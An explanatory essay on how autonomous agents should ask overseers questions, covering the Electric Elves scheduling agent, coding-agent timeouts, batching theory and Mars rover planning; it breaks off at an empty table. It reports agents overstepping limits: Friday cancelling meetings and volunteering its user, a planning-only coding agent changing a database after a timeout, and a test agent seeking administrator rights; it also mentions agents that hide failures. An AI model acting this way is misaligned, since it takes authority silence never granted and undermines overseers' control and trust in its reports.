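The first version learned from examples when it should ask its user. It then waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in a meeting room without knowing whether the user was coming. The team added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. This worked better at first, but led to several memorable failures:

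- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- One postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- The Friday that had cancelled the division director's meeting also volunteered its user for a presentation the user did not want to give.

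When the five-minute time limit passed without an answer from the user, the agent, Friday, was no better at deciding whether to cancel a meeting than it had been when it asked.

The team replaced the learned rules with a planner that compared whole sequences of actions. It weighed how likely the user was to reply, how much a mistake would matter and how many people were waiting. Users took about five minutes to answer at their desks and about an hour on a handheld device, so the best plan depended on where they were. The researchers calculated these expected values, rounded here, for three plans:

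| Meeting and location of user | Decide alone | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 15 | 42 | 42 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 15 | 31 | 28 |
| Large meeting, user in office | 15 | 31 | 31 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 15 | 15 | 8 |

Asking and waiting forever had a large negative value in every case, because losses in the model grow exponentially as the meeting goes by. Postponing a large meeting for an absent user was also a poor choice because it inconvenienced many people and was unlikely to produce a reply.

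Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were moved or called off, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes themselves. None of the four failures happened again. That is encouraging, but the users included the system's designers, and there was no comparison group. The researchers also acknowledge that it would have been hard to judge whether each decision was the best one.

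Users also wanted some control over the planner. They could forbid particular actions, and some banned their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime. A few started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) lists privacy and office norms among the project's main lessons.

Friday needed less planning to decide when to stop taking offers from people willing to give a presentation. The circumstances hardly changed from week to week, and the team found that three lines of code, which waited for a human and then decided, did about as well as the full planner. A fixed timeout can work when reply times and stakes are stable.

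### Timeouts in coding agents

Some recent coding agents have repeated Friday's mistake. *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, a 2026 bug report about the AI coding program Cursor, describes an agent that was only supposed to plan. When nobody answered its questions in time, it went ahead with the plan and tried to change a database. Cursor's staff called this a known issue and advised the user who reported it to answer before the time ran out. In *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, a programmer complains that Claude Code chose an answer itself after 60 seconds, while the programmer was still thinking.

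These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common the problem is. But in *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a discussion on Cursor's forum, a staff member identified one cause. The software reported a timeout to the model as if the user had skipped the question, so the model could not tell whether the user was happy to let it choose or had stepped away.

A timeout suits a question about preferences, where a wrong guess is easy to correct, but not a request for permission, because silence gives the agent no new authority. Two agent systems from autumn 2026 make this distinction. In *Nexus* (2026), questions have a time limit, but an action that needs consent must wait for approval. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system for scientific work that never automatically approves permission requests or high-risk confirmations, however much independence the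 user has granted. The system also tracks whether anyone is there to answer, so that an unattended agent can stop spending money instead of waiting forever.

### Searching, asking or working

An agent can keep working while it waits. According to the *2.4 · Changelog*, Cursor's agents can read files, make edits and run commands while a question is pending, and use the answer when it comes. Wang and colleagues work out how an agent should use this time. In each period of their model, the agent can either search the records or do work that does not depend on the answer. The human is available in only some periods, at random.

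Searching gets less promising each time it fails. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is on file, and *s* the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

*q*(*k*) = *p* · *s* · (1 − *s*)^*k* / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *s*)^*k*]

The numerator is the chance that the answer is on file, that *k* searches miss it and that the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance that *k* searches fail for any reason, including that there is nothing to find. With a 60% chance that the answer is on file and a 50% chance of finding it per search, the figures are:

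| Failed searches so far | Chance the answer is on file | Chance the next search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 43% | 21% |
| 2 | 27% | 14% |
| 3 | 16% | 8% |
| 4 | 9% | 4% |
| 5 | 4% | 2% |

An agent with no other work left needs one threshold for asking and another for stopping its search after it has asked. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the penalty is 1 for each period of delay, 1 for the human's time to answer, and 0.1 for each search. The human is available half the time, so the average wait is two periods. While the question is pending, a successful search saves two periods of delay and the human's answering time, a total penalty of 3. Searching is worthwhile while its chance of success is above 0.1/3, or 3.3%, so the agent should stop after five failed searches.

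An agent that hasn't yet asked has an extra reason to search, because a success could spare the human an interruption. If the penalty for notifying the human is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. At a penalty of 3 it should ask after one failed search, at 8 after three, and at 60 after six. At 60, it searches longer before asking than it would if a question were already pending.

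Other work can make it better to ask sooner. Suppose a notification costs 1, there is a 50% chance that the answer is on file, and a single search will settle whether it is. The other costs are the same as before. The expected total costs are:

| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the human is busy |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

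An agent with nothing else to do should search first, because it would otherwise waste the time. An agent with other work should ask first, because if the human is available, the answer will arrive while the agent does that work, whereas searching would delay it.

Designers can sometimes create such work by reordering a task. The agent with the sales report, for example, could collect every sale with its exact time, then group the sales by day once it knows the time zone.

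Asking first is better here only because the agent can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. If it had to stop searching after asking, the total cost of asking first would be 4.00, and it should search first. Being able to withdraw the question therefore makes the agent ask earlier, which raises the probability that the human has to answer, from 50% to 75%. The human does more work, but the total cost falls from 3.60 to 3.55 because the task finishes sooner.

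That saving is small, but the pattern held when Wang and colleagues varied the settings. Being able to withdraw questions always lowered the total cost, and it increased the number of human answers in 19% to 40% of settings. An extra period of other work increased the number of answers in at least 88%. Asking few questions is therefore a poor sign that an agent is using its overseer's time well, although the trade-off changes when several agents compete for the same person.

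Withdrawing a question is riskier in practice than in the model, where whatever a search finds is correct. If the agent finds a delivery limit from last year's order and withdraws its question, the buyer loses the chance to say that the limit has changed. If the agent sent a short note saying what it found and where, the buyer could object.

Answers can go out of date too. While an overseer considers three options, the agent may discover that one of them is impossible and replace it. The system in *Research-Native by Construction* gives each question an identifier computed from the decision and its list of choices. If the choices change before a reply arrives, the identifiers no longer match and the software rejects the reply. This prevents a late reply of "option two" from approving something the overseer never saw.

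## When should questions be sent together?

An agent with several questions can send them one at a time or together, as a batch. A batch needs only one round trip and interrupts the overseer once. But the agent has to write every question before it has any answers, so it may ask some that an earlier answer would have made irrelevant. If the questions come up at different times, the agent also has to hold the first ones until it has the rest.

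### Branching question lists

Suppose the records agent must choose one of eight places to file a project's documents. It first needs to know whether the project is finished. If it is, the agent next needs to know whether a client paid for it; if it isn't, the agent needs to know whether another department has taken it over. The third question likewise depends on the second answer. At one question a day, the agent needs three questions and three days.

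The agent could instead send a branching list, with instructions such as "if yes, go to question 2". The list needs one first question, two versions of the second and four of the third. As a compromise, the agent could ask the first question alone and then send a short list covering the other two steps.

| Plan | Questions sent | Days |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 3 | 3 |
| First question, then a short list | 4 | 2 |
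| Full branching list | 7 | 1 |

If the overseer reads every question, the agent should ask one at a time when a day's delay is less of a burden than reading one question, and send the full list when a day's delay is worse than reading three. Between those two points, the compromise is best.

An overseer who follows the instructions answers only three of the seven questions, so a short branching list is usually a good choice. But each further step roughly doubles the length of the list, and a decision with ten steps would need 1,023 questions.

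When answers are predictable, the agent can send only the questions on the most likely branch. If it can predict each answer with 90% confidence, those three questions are enough 81% of the time, and the exchange takes one day. Otherwise, the agent sends follow-up questions, which brings the overall average to 3.3 questions and 1.2 days.

The agent doesn't need a branching list if the overseer already knows where the documents belong. It can number the eight places and ask three questions whose wording does not depend on any answer:

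- Is the right place one of 1, 2, 3 and 4?
- Is it one of 1, 2, 5 and 6?
- Is it an odd number?

Each combination of answers identifies exactly one place. Showing the overseer all eight places and asking them to choose one would be even simpler. Branching is useful when the overseer can't name the right place and has to work it out from facts about the project.

Even then, asking one at a time can take fewer questions. If one of the eight places is right 65% of the time and the others are equally likely, an agent that asks about the usual place first will need two questions, and so two days, on average. The fixed set always takes three questions but only one day.

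### How many rounds of feedback are enough?

An agent that makes the same kind of decision many times can learn from the results of its earlier choices. Suppose an agent replies to a million customer emails in either of two styles. Each customer rates the reply from 0 to 1, but the agent sees the ratings only after each batch of replies. Mathematicians call this a batched bandit problem.

Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, analyse a policy called explore-then-commit:

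1. In the first batch, the agent uses both styles equally often.
2. When the ratings arrive, it tests whether one style is clearly better. If so, it uses that style from then on.
3. If not, it keeps using both equally in the next batch and tests again.
4. Before the last batch, it commits to the style with the higher average, because ratings from that batch will arrive too late to use.

With *M* batches and *T* decisions, the worst-case regret grows as:

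*T*^(1 / (2 − 2^(1−*M*)))

The table shows what this means for a million decisions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Batches | Worst-case regret | Decisions made by the end of each batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000; 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 2,700; 139,000; 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000; 1,000,000 |
| Constant feedback | 1,000 | After every decision |

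A few rounds are enough because a difference that is hard to detect loses few points per reply. Detecting a difference of Δ between the two styles' average ratings takes roughly 1/Δ² ratings. With three batches, the first 2,700 replies can lose at most 2,700 points. If neither style is clearly better by then, the difference is probably below 1/√2,700, or about 0.019, so the next 136,000 replies lose at most about 2,600 points. If neither is clearly better after that, the difference is probably below 0.0027, and the remaining 861,000 replies lose at most about 2,300 points.

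The first batch has to be short because the agent has no data yet, and one style could be far worse than the other. With three equal batches, the agent would send its first 333,000 replies without any feedback.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extend the result to any number of options. They also show that choosing each batch's length based on earlier results hardly improves on a schedule fixed in advance. The number of batches needed to do nearly as well as with constant feedback grows extremely slowly with the number of decisions. Going from a million decisions to a trillion adds only about one batch.

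Perchet and colleagues ran simulations to compare five batches with a standard method called UCB2. With one type of data and 10,000 to 40,000 decisions, five batches gave lower regret than UCB2, which used about 50 batches. They also considered a medical study that has to wait six months for the results of each batch. The study would take a year and a half with their schedule, and 28 years with the 56 batches that UCB2 might use.

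These results concern the worst case. When one option is far better than the other, constant feedback can lose much less than 1,000 points, and Gao and colleagues show that matching that smaller loss takes many more batches. Batching also makes feedback less frequent without reducing how much the agent needs. An overseer who had to rate the replies personally would face 2,700 in the first batch.

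The emails in this example are interchangeable, but real cases differ. *Batched Nonparametric Bandits via k-Nearest Neighbor UCB* (Arya, 2025) describes a method that judges each action by how it worked in similar earlier cases. The schedule again spreads the regret so that no batch dominates the total. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if ten numbers describe each case and close calls are fairly rare, Arya's formula gives a regret of about 139,000 for a million decisions in two batches, and about 100,000 with unlimited batches. More frequent feedback helps little here because the agent's main difficulty is that it has seen too few similar cases.

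All of these guarantees assume that mistakes are recoverable. A bad reply loses at most one point, so the agent can recover from sending over a thousand of them while it finds out which style is better. Liaw and Plaut point out that bounding the rewards this way makes every error in a bandit problem recoverable.

Suppose instead that one option has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a permanent disaster each time the agent tries it. An agent that tries it 1,350 times in the first batch has a 74% chance of causing at least one disaster, and nobody will see the results until the batch is over. Avoiding every untried action doesn't solve the problem, because an untried action could lead to either permanent disaster or permanent paradise. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The records agent can safely compare two ways of naming files in batches, but it should ask before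 it tries a new rule for deleting them.

### Choosing questions for a batch

An agent that fills a batch with its highest-scoring questions may ask almost the same thing ten times. If a question about one payroll folder is valuable, questions about the other payroll folders probably are too, but the first answer may settle most of them. The agent would notice this if it asked one question at a time, but when it sends a batch, it has to avoid the repetition in advance.

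Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, address this for robots that learn what a person wants by showing pairs of movements and asking which is better. Their method gives each possible question a score *q* for its expected information gain, and each pair of questions a similarity *S* between 0 and 1. It puts these into a table with the entries:

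*L*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢ · *S*ᵢⱼ · *q*ⱼ

The value of a batch is the determinant of the part of the table that covers its questions. A determinant is a single number calculated from a square table. For two questions it equals:

*q*₁² · *q*₂² · (1 − *S*₁₂²)

This is high when both scores are high and the questions are different, and zero when the questions are identical.

Suppose questions A, B and C score 1, 0.9 and 0.6. A and B have a similarity of 0.95, and C has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The pair A and B has a value of 0.08, while the pair A and C has a value of 0.36. The method therefore picks A and C, although B scores higher than C.

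For a batch of ten, the robot does the following:

1. It generates 500,000 possible comparisons and scores each one using 1,000 guesses about what the person wants.
2. It keeps the 200 with the highest scores.
3. It builds the batch one question at a time, always adding the question that makes the determinant largest.
4. It gets answers to all ten, updates its belief and starts again.

Building the batch step by step may miss the best combination, but there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten questions from 200, far too many to check.

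Bıyık and colleagues tested six ways of choosing a batch of questions on five simulated tasks, including driving and landing a spacecraft, with 100 simulated users per task. The determinantal method learned the users' preferences best in four of the tasks. In the landing task, successive elimination did best. It repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the one with the lower score. Choosing the ten highest-scoring questions did worst overall.

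The batch methods computed each question in less than four seconds, while a robot that asked one at a time took 36 to 146 seconds. The comparison is uneven because the one-at-a-time robot designed each question from scratch instead of picking from a ready-made set. For an agent that gets one reply a day, batching would mainly save round trips. Sending 60 questions ten at a time would take six days instead of 60.

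The simulated users always answered according to their true preferences. Bıyık and colleagues also tested ten real people, who answered 150 questions on each of two tasks. About 70 answers were enough to learn sensible driving. But these questions came from successive elimination, so the determinantal method has shown its advantage only with simulated users.

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, prove that a batch chosen by successive elimination always contains the question with the highest score. Batches of ten therefore need no more rounds than asking one question at a time to reach the same guaranteed level of learning, even if the other nine questions teach the robot nothing. But they may need ten times as many questions, which is a heavy burden if a person has to answer them all.

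Bıyık and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and increasing their size, because the first answers teach the robot the most. This suggestion agrees with the theory of batched bandits, although they leave testing it to future work.

Choosing diverse questions can be a mistake when answers are unreliable, because a method that penalises similarity would avoid asking two people the same question. The determinantal method does not depend on information gain, so the records agent could instead score each question by the value of its answer.

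*QuickScope* (2026) searches for test questions that language models get wrong. To fill a batch, it simulates which questions a one-at-a-time search would pick next if every result came out as expected, then sends those questions together. This resembles sending only the most likely branch of a question list.

### How people handle a batch

People may review the last item in a batch less carefully than the first. Some of the best evidence comes from code review, in which programmers check each other's changes before accepting them. Popular review tools list the changed files alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (2022) analysed 219,476 sets of changes and found that files near the top of the list received more comments, even after allowing for differences such as the number of lines added.

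The researchers then ran an experiment with 106 people, planting two defects in two files and switching the order of the files. Position made no difference for one type of defect. For the other, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. If half of the reviewers would find such a defect when its file came first, about 26% would find it when the file came last.

Reviewers also give each item less attention when a batch is longer. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) found that each additional file cut the odds that a given file would get any comment by about 8.7%. Ten more files would cut them by about 60%. Files near the top of the list got more comments, yet they were also disproportionately likely to contain bugs that reviewers had missed, perhaps because many comments concerned style or asked for explanations.

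These figures may not apply to answering an agent's questions, which is a different task from looking for bugs. Still, an agent can easily put its most important question first and keep the list short. If it sends similar batches regularly, it can vary the order so that the same kind of question doesn't always come last.

### Tests on language models

Language models are often poor at planning a batch of questions because they underestimate how much they don't know. Zitnik Lab gave models logic puzzles with missing facts and asked how many more facts they needed. When two facts were missing, the models guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

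The models also had trouble choosing which facts to ask for. In puzzles with three missing facts, GPT-5 could list up to four facts, but its lists included an average of only 42% of the necessary ones. When it asked one question at a time, it learned enough to solve the puzzle in 95.5% of cases, using an average of 4.7 questions. The extra questions explain some of the difference. But when the researchers fixed the total number of questions, models still often learned more by spreading them over several turns, both in the logic puzzles and in problems about gene regulation.

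School mathematics was an exception. Models that could ask for only one number per turn often stopped early and guessed. When four numbers were missing, gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, collected everything it needed in only 60% of problems. Sending questions together can help a model like this by making it ask for everything before it loses track.

In medical cases, models were less accurate when they asked the right questions in the wrong order. For example, the right examination for pelvic pain depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. A branching list of questions would preserve the order.

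Feedback between attempts can also help. *Seq@K* (2026) compared agents that attempted a task up to five times independently with agents that revised their work after feedback on each attempt. On one set of 28 tasks, independent attempts solved at most about 14%, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% with feedback.

More rounds do not help if the questions are bad. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 asked 1.71 times on average in sessions where it asked at all, while a Claude model always asked once. Claude succeeded in 11% of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, though according to the paper, other differences between the models could explain this.

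*Claw-Eval* (2026) tested 13 models in 38 simulated consultations in which the user revealed important facts only gradually. The number of rounds explained less than 1% of the variation in the models' success, while a score for how well they targeted their questions and how logically they gathered information explained 76%.

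## How do rover teams direct a machine they cannot steer in real time?

A Mars rover team sends its instructions in a batch, usually once a Martian day, and sees the results only after the rover has acted. The signal's round trip takes at most about 45 minutes, which is a small part of the delay. The team also needs hours to study the rover's data and write the next plan, and the rover usually receives new commands only in the Martian morning.

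### One planning cycle

For NASA's Perseverance rover, a typical cycle goes like this:

1. Once the rover has done most of its work for the day, an orbiter passes overhead and relays its data to Earth.
2. Downlink engineers check the rover's health, find out where it stopped and whether anything went wrong, and report to the uplink planners.
3. Scientists and engineers agree on what to do next. The rover's drivers, known as rover planners, choose a route.
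4. Software checks the plan, for example by calculating how long the drive will take, and the team runs it in a simulation.
5. The team sends the plan in time for the rover's next morning.
6. The rover carries out the plan while the team waits.

On earlier missions, rover planners wrote and maintained the drive commands themselves. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues) describes a newer tool in which planners sketch the route on screen. Software turns the sketch into commands and updates them whenever the sketch changes.

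Orbiters in low, Sun-synchronous orbits around Mars make contact with rovers at roughly the same times each Martian day, or sol, according to *The History of the Use of Orbiter Relay at Mars* (Gladden and Waggoner, 2025). Because a sol is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth, each contact comes about 40 minutes later every Earth day, as Tech Briefs explains. If data arrive at 8 a.m. one day, they arrive at about 6 p.m. fifteen days later, when a team that keeps office hours is going home.

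Planners call a cycle "restricted" when data on how the last sol went arrive too late to inform the next plan. The team could avoid this by starting work 40 minutes later each day, but people can't easily keep those hours for years. In a restricted cycle, the team can schedule work that does not depend on the missing data, such as weather readings, or write one plan for several sols.

The team also sends longer plans before weekends and holidays. In April 2022, Perseverance drove 700 metres over three sols without receiving a new route from Earth. NASA considers such a drive harder than three separate drives of the same total length, because the plan is more complex and there is more uncertainty.

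### Saving round trips

Perseverance always waits for people on Earth before it takes certain steps. To study the inside of a rock, the rover grinds away a patch of the surface, then holds instruments a few centimetres above it. Verma, Maimone and colleagues explain in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* that people always inspect the patch before the rover places the instruments, because grinding sometimes shatters the rock.

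The team used to spend another cycle choosing where to grind, so each patch took three cycles. Engineers then automated most of the analysis, which cut it from hours to seconds and removed one cycle. The team had to work without close-up pictures of the rock and accept more uncertainty about where the drill would land. It still required 99.7% confidence wherever a miss could damage the rover, but only 87% where a miss would spoil the measurement. The rover ground the next six patches without a fault and placed its instruments on all of them.

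The team also separates long-range planning from daily planning, which Castano and colleagues call the strategic and tactical cycles. Strategic planners use pictures from orbit to choose a route over several kilometres, so the daily team only has to plan the next stretch.

In 2022, strategic planners for the Perseverance rover compared two routes to an ancient river delta. The shorter route crossed unexplored sand ripples and would have taken more sols (Martian days) of driving, with a higher risk that drives would stop early. The planners chose the longer route, and the rover covered 5,063 metres in 31 sols, more than in its previous 13 months on Mars.

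### What the rover decides for itself

Rover planners choose how much freedom to give the rover on each part of a drive. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, give the distance driven in each mode up to December 2025:

| Drive mode | What the rover does | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Maps the ground ahead and steers around hazards | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Maps the ground ahead and stops if there is a hazard in its path | 0.6% |
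| Unguarded | Follows the path sent from Earth | 23.4% |
| Avoid keep-out zones | Steers around areas that people have marked, without examining the ground | 0% |

Maimone and colleagues say that over 90% of Perseverance's driving has been autonomous. But this type of count, which Verma and colleagues also use, includes unguarded drives on which the rover mapped the ground but did not use the map. In Verma and colleagues' figures, those drives made up about 15% of the distance driven, while the rover found its own way around hazards for about three-quarters of the distance.

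AutoNav, the rover's self-driving software, recognises hazards such as large rocks and steep slopes by their shape. It can't recognise loose sand, so people mark possible sand traps as keep-out zones. They do the same for rocks that scientists want to keep intact and for sample tubes left on the ground. They can also draw keep-in zones, which the rover must not leave.

The rover's position becomes less certain as it drives, so the software gradually enlarges the keep-out zones and shrinks the keep-in zones. Eventually the software finds no safe path, and the rover stops.

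In February 2026, the team tested a way for the rover to correct its own estimate of its position. After driving 159 metres, Perseverance photographed its surroundings and matched the images to an orbital map stored onboard. This can reduce the uncertainty in its position to a metre or two without help from Earth. The processor that does the matching has faulty memory, so the software accepts a position only if two runs agree. In this test, the first run failed and the next two agreed.

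Every drive also has conditions for stopping. An autonomous drive normally ends when its time runs out, but the rover will stop earlier if it can't find a safe path, its wheels slip too much, or a motor draws too much current.

The rover has two separate tilt limits. In August 2024 the team allowed AutoNav to plan routes with a tilt of up to 24 degrees. Another process measures the rover's actual tilt eight times a second and stops the rover at 25 degrees, which gives some protection if AutoNav misjudges a slope.

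Rover planners sometimes relax a limit when they know how much harm a mistake could do. Perseverance compares pictures to measure its progress and check whether its wheels are spinning in place. In late 2024, it reached ground so featureless that this method kept failing, which cut two drives short. For the next drive, planners switched off the rule that stops the rover after such failures and instead required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose 20 metres because the rover's design should let it free itself after spinning its wheels in place for that distance. The ground was also firm, so the rover was unlikely to sink.

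### Letting the rover set its own schedule

For more than two years after landing, Perseverance started every activity at a time people had set in advance. Planners could not predict exactly how long an activity would take or how cold the rover would be, so they allowed extra time and energy, according to JPL (2024). As a result, the rover often sat idle.

On 5 October 2023, a program called On Board Planner began scheduling the Perseverance rover's activities. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, report that it has significantly reduced idle time. The team still decides what the rover should do and under what conditions, but the planner sets the timing. According to JPL (2025), it makes a new schedule when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or finishes early or late, and when a timer goes off.

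The planner has been especially useful when something went wrong. Soon after it took over, two attempts to collect a rock sample failed. Each time, it cancelled the heating and computer time that the rover no longer needed, saving nearly 40% of the battery's charge. The third attempt succeeded, and the same weekend plan still had room for a drive of more than 300 metres. Verma and colleagues estimate that getting that far would otherwise have taken three more weekday planning cycles.

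On another occasion, the robotic arm took almost 30 minutes longer to warm up than predicted. The planner waited until the arm was warm. Under the old system, the rover would have tried to move the arm on schedule and stopped with a fault, so waiting saved two planning cycles.

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that the planner had run more than 400 plans and 12,000 activities by December 2025. The planner has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026).

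In its first year, the planner saved about 10% of the energy from the rover's generator, but about half of that went unused. The power model on the ground was too conservative, so the team asked the rover to do less than it could. The battery was still more than 90% full at the end of 35 of 45 weekend plans.

Castano and colleagues propose also letting future spacecraft choose some of their goals. Scientists would send a spacecraft more goals than it could achieve, ranked by priority, and it would drop the least important ones if it ran short of time or power. Before sending the goals, the team would simulate many ways the mission could unfold and adjust the ranking if they disliked the software's choices.

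### When commands stop coming

Landers and orbiters commonly have a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a valid command arrives. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft's own radio may be at fault, so the software tries a backup receiver or another antenna. After a serious fault, a spacecraft can enter safe mode, where it stops its scientific work, maintains its power supply and temperature, and waits for commands from Earth.

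A spacecraft in either situation does less than usual or tries to restore contact, whereas the Cursor agent went ahead with its plan when nobody answered.

Teams can prepare for communication gaps they know are coming. Around the start of 2026, Mars was behind the Sun and commands might not have arrived intact, so Perseverance stayed parked for about a month, according to IFLScience. Events on Earth can also cause gaps, as in January 2025, when wildfires near JPL forced the rover team to suspend operations for twelve days.

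Engineers gave Ingenuity, the helicopter that travelled to Mars with Perseverance, a default behaviour for permanent loss of contact. After rotor damage ended its flights in January 2024, they sent a final software update that programmed it to record the condition of its systems, take pictures and store the results each time it starts up. It could continue for years before its storage fills up. Perseverance last made contact with it in November 2024, and it may still be collecting data that nobody can receive.

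### What happens without self-driving?

In March 2024, Perseverance entered rocky, sloping terrain where AutoNav often could not find a path. For about two months, people planned the drives and sent the rover only as far as they could see that the ground was safe. It averaged 43 metres a sol over 35 drives, compared with 130 metres a sol over 143 drives using AutoNav.

The terrain accounts for some of this difference. People took over because the ground was unusually hard to cross, while the self-driven average includes long stretches of easy ground. Nobody tested both methods on the same terrain, so the figures don't measure how much distance the rover lost when people took over.

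AutoNav's settings were also part of the problem. Engineers had limited it to slopes of up to 16 degrees, based on how a test rover performed in pure sand dunes. In April 2024 they raised the limit to 20 degrees and reduced the clearance required under the rover's belly from 25 to 20 centimetres. When AutoNav still struggled on the way up the crater rim, they ran thousands of simulations and raised the slope limit to 24 degrees. In the following weeks, no drive ended because AutoNav couldn't find a path, although several ended because the wheels slipped.

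In June 2025, Perseverance drove a record 412 metres in one Martian day, 98% of it using AutoNav, the mode that steers around hazards. On 11 October 2026 it broke the record for total distance driven on another world, according to NASA (2026). *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (Gough, 2026) puts the total at 45.22 kilometres and gives AutoNav much of the credit.

### Routes written by Claude

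On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes planned by generative AI for the first time, driving 210 metres and then 246 metres, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Rover planners normally choose the waypoints, the fixed points where the rover takes up new instructions. For these drives, Anthropic's model Claude, running on Earth, chose them.

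Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* and JPL's account together describe these steps:

1. Engineers gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving the rover.
2. Claude studied orbital images and slope data to find hazards such as boulders and sand ripples.
3. It built a route from ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in a language designed for Mars rovers.
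4. Engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.
5. Rover planners reviewed the route, made small changes and sent it to Mars.

JPL says Claude created the route without input from human route planners. This appears to describe only the first draft, since Anthropic reports that people edited it. Part of the route went through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, so the rover planners divided that part of the route into shorter segments. A reviewer who had only Claude's information might have missed the problem too.

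Two successful drives can't show how often Claude would plan a bad route, especially since AutoNav can steer around some obstacles between waypoints. The engineers estimate that Claude could halve route-planning time, but neither account gives measured times. If the estimate is right, a team could wait longer for data before planning and might have fewer restricted days.

The method was apparently not yet routine in August 2026, when Loupia (2026) wrote in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* that NASA was still testing an AI tool for preparing routes.

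### Working out what the rover did

When a rover makes its own decisions, people have to reconstruct them afterwards, partly because those decisions can hide faults. In one of Castano and colleagues' scenarios, a spacecraft is mapping Neptune's moon Triton when its camera resets. The software rearranges the remaining pictures to cover as much of the surface as possible. The team could receive a nearly complete map and overlook the reset.

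Perseverance takes about one pair of navigation pictures per metre, so a 200-metre drive produces more than 250 megabytes. The rover can't send them all, and the memory that holds them has room for only 540 images. One long drive can add more than 400, so the next one may overwrite them. Rankin and colleagues describe how the team chose what to keep:

- After certain faults, the rover automatically sends the last few pairs at high priority.
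- From an ordinary drive, the team usually keeps every fifth pair, which is enough to rebuild a map of most of the ground.
- It also keeps the last five pairs from most drives, to see what is underneath the parked rover.
- If engineers notice odd behaviour, they can request more pictures, provided the rover hasn't overwritten them.

The regular sample matters because a fault can occur on a drive that ends normally. In 2024, while investigating why a drive had stopped, engineers found that a steering motor had kept turning after the software released control of it. They then searched older data and found the same fault on six earlier drives.

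### Does this approach work for other AI agents?

An overseer could direct the records agent in much the same way. They could give it a ranked list of jobs, put some folders off limits, set a time for it to stop and let it choose the order of the work. They could rehearse the job on a copy of the archive. If the overseer stopped replying, the agent could leave every doubtful folder where it was and continue with safe work.

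Separate software should enforce the limits, as it does for the rover's tilt. If the list of forbidden folders appears only in the agent's instructions, the agent can ignore it. In the software-repair tests by Chen and colleagues, one agent that lacked permission to change a folder tried to gain administrator rights. Some limits are also harder to turn into software than a limit on tilt, because no sensor can detect whether somebody still relies on a folder.

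Few overseers have as much staff or training as the rover team. Up to 60 engineers have worked on Perseverance's driving, arm and sampling systems, and a new rover planner may train half-time for a year. An office worker may supervise several agents without being trained to do so.

Even the rover team has been short of people. It lost 25 members between September 2024 and December 2025, and because of budget cuts it could replace only 40% of them. Earlier, in February 2024, layoffs took more than a third of the engineers who analyse data from the arm. The rest kept up with daily operations but at first had no time to develop tools or investigate unexplained faults. An overseer with too many agents may likewise keep answering their questions but never fix whatever causes them.

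Accurate simulators are also rarer outside spaceflight. Engineers can model a rover's wheels and motors, but an office agent deals with people and websites that may respond unpredictably. Mars can be unpredictable too. Planners expected one hill to be easy because it looked like ground rovers had crossed before, but it gave so little grip that many drives ended early.

For a time, the team also could not use its test rover on Earth because engineers had removed some of the rover's motors for other tests. When new driving software was ready in August 2025, the team installed it on the Mars rover but left the untested features switched off. An overseer can likewise leave an agent's new abilities switched off until they have been tested.

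The most important difference is that Perseverance has no aims of its own. AutoNav can misjudge a slope and a sensor can fail, but these errors are not attempts to make a drive look better than it was. Once engineers have allowed for faults, they can treat the rover's records as evidence. They could not do the same with records written by an AI agent that had learned in training to hide its failures.

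## What happens when many agents share one overseer?

When several agents send questions to one overseer, the wait for an answer depends mostly on how close the overseer is to full capacity.

Suppose an overseer takes three minutes on average to answer a question, and so can answer 20 an hour, and each agent asks one question an hour. With 16 agents, a question waits 12 minutes on average before the overseer gets to it. With 19 agents, it waits 57 minutes.

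| Questions per hour | Overseer's time taken up | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
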